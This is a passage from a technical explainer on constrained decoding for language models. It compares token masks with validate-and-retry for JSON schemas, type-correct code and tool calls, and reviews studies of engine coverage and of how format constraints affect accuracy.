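The test for a mask is still much easier than the calculation needed to sample from the constrained distribution. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows this for the rule that an output must have exactly a given number of tokens. A mask can enforce this rule by counting, but sampling from the constrained distribution from left to right also requires the probability that the model would stop at that length. Pachet and Roy construct a model that first writes random values for the variables of a logical formula, then stops if they satisfy the formula and continues if they don't. The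 probability of stopping there equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing it is therefore as hard as counting the solutions, which is believed to be even harder than finding one.

Developers often control the field order. For example, LLGuidance keeps fields in the order the schema defines them, according to llama.cpp's documentation. A developer who wants a mask to enforce the total should therefore define the total after the items.

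But enforcing the total this way may not be a good idea. When the model in the earlier example left out the delivery charge, the mismatch with the total exposed the error. A mask would have forced it to write a total of 520.00, and nobody would have known an item was missing. The rule is more useful as a check on two numbers the model read separately.

### Type-correct code

Programming languages with types have rules about which operations fit which values. In TypeScript, for example, the function `parseInt` turns text into a whole number, so its input must be a string. In Mündler and colleagues' tests, on average 94% of compiler errors in TypeScript programs written by models were type errors, and only 6% were syntax errors that a grammar could have prevented. (Niels Mündler and Martin Vechev also worked on the method for diffusion models described earlier.)

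One constrained decoding program reads the code as the model writes it and records every declared name with its type. Suppose `num` is a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` needs a string, but the code can still become valid if the model converts `num` to one. To check whether such a conversion exists, the program searches a graph whose points are types and whose links are operations. In this graph, `.toString` leads from `number` to a function, and calling that function leads to a string. The program therefore allows `.toString()` but blocks `, 10)`, which would pass `parseInt` a number.

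The search could go on forever, because TypeScript allows functions that return functions without limit. Mündler and colleagues therefore stop it from exploring types much more complicated than those in question. This makes their test sound but incomplete. Any program the model finishes under it has correct types, but the mask occasionally blocks an unusual valid program.

They tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two standard sets of programming problems. The table gives results for writing programs from scratch. The middle column assumes a perfect grammar mask that turns every program with a syntax error into one that compiles.

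| Problem set | Fewer compiler errors with perfect syntax | Fewer compiler errors with type constraints |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.0% | 74.8% |
| MBPP | 4.8% | 56.0% |

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. For Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval, it rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. Most of that model's programs already compiled, so the constraints had few compilation errors to prevent.

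These results are also partly due to retrying. The type checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and applied the constraints only when retrying the rest. They did not measure how many of the retries would have compiled without constraints, but some probably would have.

In another test, the models received a program that had failed to compile along with the compiler's error message, as in retry with feedback. Gemma 2 2B tried to correct 292 HumanEval programs, and type constraints reduced the number that still didn't compile from 194 to 103. Feedback and constraints can evidently work together, at least for a small model that often fails to act on the error message.

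Many of the remaining errors came from unfinished programs. In one case, CodeLlama 34B started to call `.sort` on a number. The mask blocked it, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding operations until it ran out of time.

### ChopChop and rules about meaning

Mündler and colleagues wrote more than 11,000 lines of code to enforce one kind of rule in one language. Nagy and colleagues' system, ChopChop, aims to make such rules easier to write. A developer supplies a grammar and one or more functions called pruners. Each pruner takes a set of possible programs and removes those that break a rule. The pruners work on the structure of a program, not its text, so the developer doesn't have to deal with spaces, brackets or half-written words.

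Nagy and colleagues illustrate it with a sum of odd numbers whose total must be even. Suppose the model has written `1+2` and its two most likely next tokens are `+` and `2`.

1. ChopChop works out how the text could continue. After `1+2+`, the second number is definitely 2. After `1+22`, it begins with 22 but may have more digits.
2. It builds a description of every sum that could result. There are infinitely many, so the description refers back to itself, much as a grammar does.
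3. One pruner removes sums that contain an even number. Another keeps only sums with an even total, by combining an even part with an even part or an odd part with an odd part.
4. ChopChop checks whether any sum is left. None is left for `1+2+`, so it blocks `+`. For `1+22` there are many, including `1+221`, so it allows the `2`.

The pruner for the total only has to track whether each part is odd or even, not the total itself. Many rules become manageable when a program can replace a large set of possible values with a few categories like this.

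For a more realistic test, Nagy and colleagues asked three models to rewrite ten short formulas without changing their meaning, at five temperatures each. No program can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so ChopChop accepts only versions that it can derive from the original using a fixed list of algebraic rules, such as $x+y=y+x$. When the prompt asked for the code between backticks, the models succeeded in 26 of 150 attempts without constraints, 39 with a grammar mask and 124 with ChopChop. Under the grammar mask, CodeLlama-7B once began its answer with "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". The grammar allowed this because the words parse as a series of function calls. ChopChop would have blocked it because the words refer to variables that don't exist.

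Another test used ChopChop to enforce types in a small part of TypeScript, on 72 programming tasks. An answer counted as correct if it compiled, whether or not it solved the task.

| Method | Programs that compiled, out of 1,080 |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 781 |
| Grammar mask | 651 |
| ChopChop | 932 |
| Mündler and colleagues' type constraints | 1,035 |

The grammar mask did worse than no constraint, probably because it blocked valid code outside the small part of TypeScript that ChopChop supports. Mündler and colleagues' software supports more of the language, which probably also explains why it did better than ChopChop.

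ChopChop's type test is complete but unsound, the opposite of Mündler and colleagues' choice. It never blocks a well-typed program in the part of the language it covers, but it can let the model write a partial program that has no well-typed completion. Nagy and colleagues note that no test for this problem can be both sound and complete.

A mask can also allow a mistake and block only its consequences, much later. In one program written under the grammar mask, CodeLlama-7B declared a variable as constant and then wrote code to change it. The declaration was legal, so even ChopChop would have blocked only the later change. By then the rest of the program depended on changing the variable. Nagy and colleagues found that models rarely recover from such conflicts and often fill the remaining space with comments or blank lines. A retry would at least let the model write a different declaration.

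In *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation*, Chen, Babikian and Hernández López (2026) combine a mask with short retries to generate text in specialised languages for diagrams and similar structures. A typical rule is that a chain of steps must not loop back on itself. A grammar mask controls every token, but a separate solver tests the other rules only when the model has finished a meaningful unit, such as a link between two steps. If the solver finds that no valid diagram can follow, the program returns to the last good point and tries again. Across four languages and six models, this produced valid results 23% more often than unconstrained generation on average, and 8% more often than a grammar mask alone. Chen and colleagues argue that ChopChop's pruners can't express all the rules they need.

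### Rules that defeat both methods

Neither method can satisfy contradictory rules. Suppose a schema requires a list of at least four different currencies but permits only EUR, USD and GBP. Reject-and-retry will use up its attempts and report a failure, without showing that success was impossible. A mask that handles each rule separately will let the model write three codes and then leave it no legal way to continue. An exact mask would reject the schema at the start.

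Developers can check a schema for contradictions before using it. Baazizi and colleagues' algorithm determines whether any document can satisfy a schema, but it doesn't support `uniqueItems`, so it wouldn't catch the currency example. It can also compare two schemas by testing whether any document satisfies one and violates the other. A developer who has simplified a schema for a particular provider could use this to check whether output that satisfies the simplified version can still violate the original.

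Rules can also conflict with the facts. If a supplier has added up an invoice incorrectly, no accurate record of it will satisfy the rule about the total. A mask would force the model to change a number, and repeated error messages might lead it to do the same. The system should report the problem to a person instead.

Some rules have no complete checker. No program can determine for every possible function whether it sorts every list correctly. A developer can replace the rule with a narrower one, such as passing 50 tests within ten seconds, which a validator can check by running the finished code. A mask can't run half a function, and predicting whether any ending would pass the tests would require solving the programming problem. No test on the text can establish whether the supplier delivered the paper, because the answer depends on events outside both the record and the invoice.

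Some rules can't be written as code and need a second model to check them, but such a checker works poorly inside a mask. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that there is no known way to update the checker's verdict efficiently when the language model adds a token, so the checker has to reread the whole text each time. It also has to judge whether the text so far has any acceptable ending, rather than whether the text is acceptable as it stands. Almost every offensive sentence has an acceptable continuation, such as "and that view is wrong", so an exact mask would block very little until the text was nearly finished.

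A second model is more useful on finished text, but its mistakes matter more when good outputs are rare. Suppose it accepts every good output and 10% of bad ones. If 90% of attempts are good, only about 1% of accepted outputs are bad. If only 20% are good, about 29% of accepted outputs are bad, because the model accepts bad outputs on 8% of all attempts and good ones on 20%. Allowing more retries makes the program return an output more often, but doesn't make the accepted outputs any better.

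## How many real schemas each method handles

Both methods fail on some schemas. Most developers don't write their own masks but give a JSON Schema to a grammar engine or a provider's native mode, so they can enforce only the keywords that this software supports. A retry loop can check the whole of JSON Schema with an ordinary validator, but it works only if the model can satisfy the schema within a few attempts.

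### Six engines on JSONSchemaBench

Geng and colleagues built JSONSchemaBench from 9,558 schemas that people wrote for real software. Of these, 5,767 came from GitHub repositories, and the researchers sorted them by number of fields into Trivial (under 10), Easy, Medium, Hard (100 to 500) and Ultra. Another 1,707 describe function calls, and 1,064 describe settings for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. The invoice schema has nine fields, so it would probably count as Trivial.

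The tests used eight of the ten sets, leaving out Trivial as too easy and Ultra as too hard. Four open engines ran with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and had one attempt per schema. An engine failed a schema if it took more than 40 seconds to compile it or more than 40 seconds to generate the output. The native modes of OpenAI and Google's Gemini ran on those companies' own models, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

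Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which it then produces valid output. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a developer can rely on an engine once it has accepted a schema.

| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output | Hard: compliance rate |
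|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | under 1% | – | – |

With Guidance's masks, this small model produced valid output for 41% of the Hard schemas, up from 13% without them. OpenAI's mode rejected 91% of the Hard schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted.

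A low compliance rate can also result from timeouts, which made up most of Outlines' failures. Outlines often needed between 40 seconds and ten minutes for schemas with features such as list-length limits. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the eight sets. Most of the benchmark's authors worked at Microsoft, which also develops Guidance, but the schemas are public, so other engine developers can check the results.

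### Engines that are too strict or too loose

Geng and colleagues also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which developers normally use to check validators. It has 45 categories, most of them for a single keyword, and pairs each schema with documents marked as valid or invalid. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid document and under-constrained if it allows an invalid one. (An over-constrained mask is incomplete in the sense defined earlier, and an under-constrained one is unsound.)

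| Categories with at least one such failure, out of 45 | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine could not compile a schema | 25 | 37 | 42 | 3 |
| Over-constrained | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Under-constrained | 1 | 7 | 8 | 38 |

XGrammar compiled almost every schema, but in 38 categories it failed to fully enforce at least one rule. It still did well on GitHub Easy, probably because models often follow rules that the engine doesn't enforce. Empirical coverage therefore overstates what such an engine can guarantee, and the gap grows as models improve.

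Shepherd, in *We read the JSON Schema spec so you don't have to*, gives an example of a rule that disappears silently:

```json
{"type": "string", "format": "date", "pattern": "^2026"}
```

This schema should allow only dates in 2026. According to Shepherd, who works for .txt, XGrammar and many other engines ignore the pattern and allow any date, without an error or warning. The engine has to combine both keywords because they restrict the same string. An engine that translates schemas into grammars piece by piece can easily lose a rule. If a developer used this schema for an invoice's issue date and relied on the mask alone, a date misread as 2025 would reach the payment system.

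Shepherd compared how XGrammar and dotjson handle 59 features of JSON Schema. XGrammar supported 28, rejected 19, and accepted 12 but handled them incorrectly. Dotjson fully supported 43 and accepted but mishandled one, `oneOf`, which requires exactly one of several options to match. By default, dotjson allows more than one to match. The comparison comes from the company that makes dotjson and uses a small set of test cases, but the result for XGrammar fits what Geng and colleagues found.

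Constraints stricter than the schema can also hurt results. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of an object's fields, yet many engines require fields to follow the schema's order. Some earlier decoders for diffusion models fixed the order to keep their automata small, which ruled out valid records that a model might prefer. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a decoder that allows any order. On function calls, the diffusion model DiffusionGemma scored 82% with free ordering and 37% with a fixed order. The effect may be smaller for models that write from left to right.

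### A proof that a mask is correct

Some engine bugs are unrelated to JSON Schema. Kanghee Park and others tested several published engines directly on grammars. Some engines let the model write text outside the grammar, some blocked legal tokens, and some never finished preparing even simple grammars. XGrammar failed to compile one of the test grammars, and on others it looped or crashed while generating. The researchers then designed GreatGramma, an engine assembled from standard automata, partly to avoid such errors.

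It had one too. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, found it while proving GreatGramma correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. (Park and D'Antoni both worked on the proof.)

The bug appears with the pattern `(ab)*a`, which matches `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on. The automaton has two states. Reading `a` takes it from state 0 to state 1, where the text is complete, and reading `b` takes it back to state 0. GreatGramma's published design also allowed the end token in state 0, so that the model could stop before writing anything. But the automaton returns to state 0 after `ab`, so the model could stop there too, although `ab` doesn't match the pattern. The corrected design has a separate starting state that the automaton never returns to.

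Bhat and colleagues proved that the corrected engine's mask is sound and complete for ordinary tokens and the end token.

The proof assumes that every single character is also a token, and that the language has a white-space character that always ends the preceding word or number and otherwise has no effect. Python and YAML, in which white space carries meaning, may not qualify. Someone also has to prove that the assumptions hold for each new grammar, as Bhat and colleagues did for a small JSON-like language. The theorem starts from an existing lexer and parser, so it doesn't cover errors that arise while the engine translates the schema, such as the missing date pattern in Shepherd's example. Validating the finished record against the original schema would catch a date from the wrong year.

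### What engines and providers accept now

The coverage figures in JSONSchemaBench date from early 2025, and the software has changed since. *XGrammar-2*, for example, represents "up to a million items" as a single repeated unit, where a simple automaton would need a separate state for each item. For complex schemas, this cut preparation time from 534 to about 5 milliseconds. *XGrammar-2* reports that all outputs matched their schemas on two sets of function calls, but function calls are the easiest schemas in JSONSchemaBench.

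Native modes still support only part of JSON Schema. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, OpenAI's strict style forbids undeclared fields and requires every declared field to be present. Developers represent an optional field by allowing `null`. For example, if some invoices lack a purchase-order number, the schema must still require that field but allow `null` as its value. Developers must rewrite many ordinary schemas to meet these conditions.

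A schema rewritten for one provider may fail with another. In *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer reported that Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, rejected function definitions containing the types `boolean` and `null`. OpenAI's way of writing optional fields would have caused an error there.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often rewriting an unsupported schema works. The study's software couldn't convert 11 of 100 schemas from a common test set. The researchers rewrote six of them in an equivalent form, but for the other five they could enforce only that the output was JSON.

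### Native modes against retries

Lee and colleagues compared native modes with retries on all 9,558 schemas, using GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model. They presented the results at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Resampling and retry with feedback each allowed up to five retries.

| Model | Method | Coverage on first attempt | Final coverage | Time per schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
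| GPT-5 nano | Native mode | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Resampling | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retry with feedback | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Native mode | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Resampling | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retry with feedback | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

Retries account for the smaller part of the difference. Both models covered more schemas on their first unconstrained attempt than in native mode, by about 36 points for GPT-5 nano and 13 for Gemini. In JSONSchemaBench, however, the open engines usually beat free generation, probably because Llama-3.2-1B often fails to follow a schema without constraints. The newer models usually succeed without them and lose more from an engine's limits than they gain from its masks.

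The gap varies widely between sets of schemas:

| Set | GPT-5 nano, native | GPT-5 nano, feedback | Gemini, native | Gemini, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 97.0% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| GitHub Trivial | 60.9% | 99.1% | 89.0% | 98.9% |
| GitHub Easy | 73.9% | 99.1% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| GitHub Medium | 59.2% | 98.3% | 75.7% | 97.4% |
| GitHub Hard | 33.4% | 95.5% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
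| GitHub Ultra | 9.5% | 92.1% | 16.5% | 93.3% |
| Kubernetes | 59.9% | 99.9% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Snowplow (analytics events) | 76.9% | 99.5% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Washington Post | 43.2% | 100% | 73.6% | 100% |
| JSON Schema Store | 25.5% | 96.9% | 43.3% | 95.3% |

Feedback's largest gain over resampling was on GitHub Hard with Gemini, where it raised coverage from 87.9% to 94.2%.

These native scores are far higher than those in JSONSchemaBench, where OpenAI's mode covered 29% of GitHub Easy and Gemini's covered 7%. Providers probably extended their support during 2025, though the two studies may also have prepared the schemas differently.

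The headline figure of 50.2% doesn't match the breakdown by schema set. An average of the sets, weighted by size, reproduces Gemini's overall results, but for GPT-5 nano it gives about 64% for the native mode and 98% for feedback, both higher than the reported overall figures. Lee and colleagues label the breakdown as using reasoning tokens, so the lower overall figures may come from runs with less reasoning. If so, refused schemas can't explain all of the native failures, because a provider refuses a schema before the model starts to reason.

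### How far the comparison carries over

Coverage counts a refused schema and an invalid output as the same failure, but a refusal usually comes before the program has any data to process, and the developer may have to rewrite the schema only once. Most of the benchmark's schemas were also not meant for language models. On the function-call schemas, which were, the native modes came within two points of retries. A developer who designs a new schema around a provider's documented limits should therefore see a much smaller gap than the overall figures suggest, though one who has to use an existing Kubernetes or Washington Post schema may well see the full gap.

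The comparison also omits the best open engines. Guidance can't run through the GPT-5 nano and Gemini APIs, so the comparison tested constrained decoding on these models only through their native modes. Geng and colleagues tested the open engines, but with a far weaker model. Neither study shows how well Guidance would do with a strong open-weight model, or how many of its remaining failures a few retries would fix.

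Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every schema equal weight, whereas real use may be concentrated on schemas that engines handle better or worse than average. Use was highly concentrated in the data collected for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026), where two schemas for Chinese shopping sites accounted for nearly five million of about nine million requests from users of a library that extracts data from web pages. For a company that uses only one schema, whether its provider accepts that schema matters much more than average coverage.

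Their data do include complex schemas, though. After they limited each schema to five examples, the median request had 37 keys, roughly the size of a GitHub Medium schema. In requests handled mostly by GPT-4o mini, the share of valid responses fell from 98% to 20% once a schema had seven or more levels of nesting, and to about 65% once it had 200 or more keys. Retries with newer models do much better on large schemas, but still failed to cover 7–8% of GitHub Ultra.

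For each schema, a program can try the native mode first and switch to free generation with retries if the provider refuses the schema. It should still validate the native output, because the provider may accept a schema without enforcing every rule in it.

### Tool calls from open-weight models

When a company runs an open-weight model itself or rents it from a hosting company, the serving software determines whether the output has to follow the schema. This matters most for tool calls (also called function calls), because an agent may make hundreds of them in one task.

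vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match the reliability of Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API produced 1,286 tool calls, all of which matched their schemas. The same test on vLLM 0.11 produced only 218 valid calls. Most of the loss came from faults in how the software assembled the prompt. For example, it left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. A mask wouldn't have repaired that prompt, and a retry would have sent the same faulty prompt again.

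After fixes to the prompt, K2 made 1,325 calls, and 76% were valid. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't include, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with constrained decoding, which Moonshot calls the Enforcer. The service also standardizes the identifiers of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, so the Enforcer may not account for the whole difference between 76% and 100%.

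vLLM has since added constrained tool calls, but they aren't always on. According to vLLM's documentation, the software enforces the schema when the developer names a function or requires the model to call one. If the model may decide for itself whether to call a tool, which is the usual arrangement for an agent, vLLM enforces schemas only when the developer marks at least one tool as strict. Otherwise the model writes freely, and vLLM extracts the calls from its text. An update by Seven-Streams (2026), in *feat*, extended strict calls to more models in May.

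A strict setting may have no effect. In *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with json_schema*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Groq, a user requested strict enforcement of a schema with a single permitted value, but the model ignored the schema. The reply explained that Groq had not yet released constrained decoding. Moonshot considers such differences between hosts serious enough to publish a test suite that measures how often tool calls match their schemas. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the gap between official and third-party services widespread.

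Turning enforcement on can itself cause failures. In a July 2026 bug report, *tool_choice*, a user required tool calls from the model GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24, and the model wrote special tokens that XGrammar's automaton didn't recognize. Some requests ended in a server error, and others with more complicated tools ran until the user's program timed out.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows why developers often keep both methods. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that XGrammar constrains the model's tool calls during generation, but the setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, warns that the model occasionally writes a tool call in a format its own parser doesn't handle. This may happen because XGrammar can leave the text unconstrained until the model writes the marker that opens a tool call. If the model writes a different marker, the constraints on the call never take effect. The guide recommends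 validating each call against its schema and retrying if it fails.

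## Does constraining generation lower accuracy?

Even when an engine enforces all of a schema, the model's answers may be less accurate than in free text. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how large this loss of accuracy is and what causes it. If masks cause it, a developer can avoid it by checking finished output instead, but that won't help if the cause is asking for JSON at all, because a retry loop also asks for JSON.

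### A dispute that began in 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same questions under increasingly strict format rules. The models answered in ordinary text, then in a format described in the prompt, then in the providers' JSON modes. Each format had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Scores on reasoning tasks generally fell as the rules got stricter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3 8B averaged 75.1% in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also gave a schema.

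That last drop occurred without a mask, since the schema appeared only in the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell even further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON answers on GSM8K didn't parse, so broken formatting probably explains much of the fall.

JSON mode did worst on a task that asks the model to join the last letters of several names. Every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it had done any reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode often improved accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 diseases much more accurately in JSON mode, perhaps because the format kept it to the permitted answers.

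Tam and colleagues also tried OpenAI's Structured Outputs, then new, on GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

On all three tasks, scores were at least as high with the schema enforced as with a prompt that only asked for JSON. Scores varied by several points between prompt wordings, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Still, the results suggested that asking for JSON might lower accuracy more than enforcing the schema does.

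In *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by .txt on 20 November 2024, Will Kurt objected that the prompts for free text and for JSON were too different to compare. One prompt behind the worst JSON results told Llama 3 8B that it must "use the tool", without naming a tool, describing a schema or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a new prompt with a worked example in the right format and used Outlines to enforce it. Llama 3 8B then scored higher with the constraint than without it on GSM8K (78% vs. 77%), last letters (77% vs. 73%) and shuffled objects (44% vs. 41%).

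The last-letters test has only 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six questions and could easily be chance. The reply is much stronger evidence against the original finding that accuracy on that task fell from about 70% in free text to under 10% in JSON mode. Kurt also showed that the same recorded free-text answers scored 35%, 57% or 61%, depending on how a program extracted the final answer.

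Geng and colleagues repeated the three tasks using Kurt's prompts and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Engine | Last letters | Shuffled objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

No engine lowered a score. Some of the gain may come from cleaner formatting rather than better arithmetic, because the tests required an exact match and a mask prevents a model from writing `89,000` where the test expects `89000`. The cleaner formatting is still useful to a program that needs a number. Geng and colleagues also point out that the mask could cause an error if the model, unable to write the comma, wrote `890000` instead.

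### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured the two possible causes separately in *The Format Tax* (2026) and defended plain retries in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*.

One study tested ten models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and writing tasks, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as formats. Each model answered first in free text, then with a prompt that described the format and gave examples, and finally with the same prompt and a mask that enforced the format. The change in score between the first and second conditions shows the effect of asking for the format, and the change between the second and third shows the effect of enforcing it.

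On the three reasoning tests, asking for one of four formats in the prompt lowered the six open-weight models' scores by 3.9 percentage points on average. Masking lowered them by another 1.6 points. Of the 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a change too large to put down to chance. The prompt alone was enough to produce the change in 36 of those, and the other three showed a loss only with masking.

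Changing the prompt didn't help much. The models lost accuracy whether the prompt contained a grammar, examples or both. Accuracy fell most consistently in mathematics, while most of the differences on the science questions could have been due to chance.

The writing tests used only LaTeX, without a mask. Qwen3-8B's quality score fell from 51.5% to 37.8%. Another model judged the writing, and the markup itself might have lowered its scores, so Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had it judge the plain text. Qwen3-8B's loss shrank from 13.7 points to 10.1, and for most models removing the markup changed the score little.

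When the prompt asked for a format, three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) scored slightly higher on average than in free text, mostly because of gains on the logic puzzles. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't say whether the newer models' developers trained them specifically for formatted output, but the results show that asking for a format doesn't always lower accuracy.

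GPT-5.4 nano did badly under masks for formats other than JSON. On mathematics it scored 88.9% in free text and about 86% when only the prompt asked for XML, but 29.5% when a mask enforced the XML. Under the mask, it skipped the calculations and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. The newer model probably did worse because OpenAI trained it for structured output in JSON, and that training didn't carry over to other grammars. An average of 1.6 points can therefore hide a very large drop for one model in one format.

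Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even if its format was wrong, which is sensible for a study of reasoning. But only 55.7% of the open models' unmasked outputs had the right format, compared with 92.2% of the masked ones, so a program that needs valid JSON can't use many of the unmasked answers that were counted as correct.

### A conflicting result

Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of experiments on running open models, reached the opposite conclusion. Verma tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each, and found that enforcement usually cost more than asking. Qwen3-8B, which Lee and colleagues also tested, and Llama-3.1-8B, which Geng and colleagues tested, make it possible to compare the studies:

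| Model and test | Study | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Luv Verma | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Lee and colleagues | 84.0% | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | Luv Verma | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Luv Verma | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Geng and colleagues | – | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |

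Asking Qwen3-8B for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points on grade-school problems and lowered it by 11.5 on competition problems. The prompts and schemas also differed, but the difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the gap. Lee and colleagues chose hard tests, while a modern 8-billion-parameter model can solve GSM8K problems without using all its capacity. The small drop in accuracy that Verma found from asking for JSON is therefore compatible with the larger drop that Lee and colleagues found.

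Two of the accuracy losses from enforcement that Verma reports, 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, aren't far from Lee and colleagues' average either, and Verma calls the second figure noisy. Most of the conflict comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points. As with GPT-5.4 nano and XML, a single model's accuracy collapsed under a particular mask.

Llama-3.1-8B doesn't always collapse under constrained decoding. In Geng and colleagues' tests, its GSM8K accuracy rose with every engine. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) ran it on GSM8K with vLLM, as Verma did, and it scored 79.5% with XGrammar enforcing a reasoning field and an answer field.

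A schema that leaves no room for intermediate reasoning could cause a loss of this size, but that explanation is unlikely because Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% under the same schema. Some detail of the prompt or schema may have lowered Llama's accuracy but not Qwen's. A developer could run into the same problem without noticing, because the output would still be valid JSON. Verma recommends measuring accuracy with and without enforcement on the exact model and schema being used, and considering relying on the prompt alone if the model already writes valid JSON reliably.

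An early mistake in the same experiment shows that a length limit can easily look like an effect of the output format. Qwen3-8B first scored 27.2% in free text because Verma had left on its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the visible answer. Most answers ran out of tokens before the model reached a result. With thinking mode off, the score rose to 90.9%.

Verma's tests on function calls showed no loss of accuracy from enforcing a schema. With or without a mask, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right function and arguments 55.5% of the time, and Mistral-7B did so 54.5% of the time. Qwen3-8B improved from 52.0% to 57.5%, probably because the mask corrected the format of some calls that were otherwise right. Function calls need little visible working, and the model that lost 25 points on arithmetic lost no accuracy on them.

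### Field names and faulty masks

Le's main experiment changed only the name of the reasoning field, which was either `steps` or a full instruction, "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Field names in a model's output become part of its context like any other text, so a name can influence what follows. XGrammar enforced the schema in every run, and Le varied which name appeared in the prompt and which one the mask required.

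| Model, GSM8K | `steps` in both | Instruction in mask only | Instruction in prompt only | Instruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

The longer name helped Qwen2.5-7B most when only the mask used it. Both Llama models lost accuracy in that case, but gained when the prompt used the same name. They seem to have lost accuracy because the prompt described one record and the mask forced them to write another. This fits Kurt's advice to check that the prompt contains exactly the structure the engine will enforce. Such a mismatch alone probably doesn't explain Verma's result, since it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 3.2 points here.

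The effects were less consistent on the harder MATH-500 problems. Most changes were small enough to be due to chance, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 41.8% to 24.0% when only the mask used the longer name. All these scores come from masked output, so they don't measure how masking itself affects accuracy, but they show that two studies of "JSON on GSM8K" can differ by ten points because of one field name.

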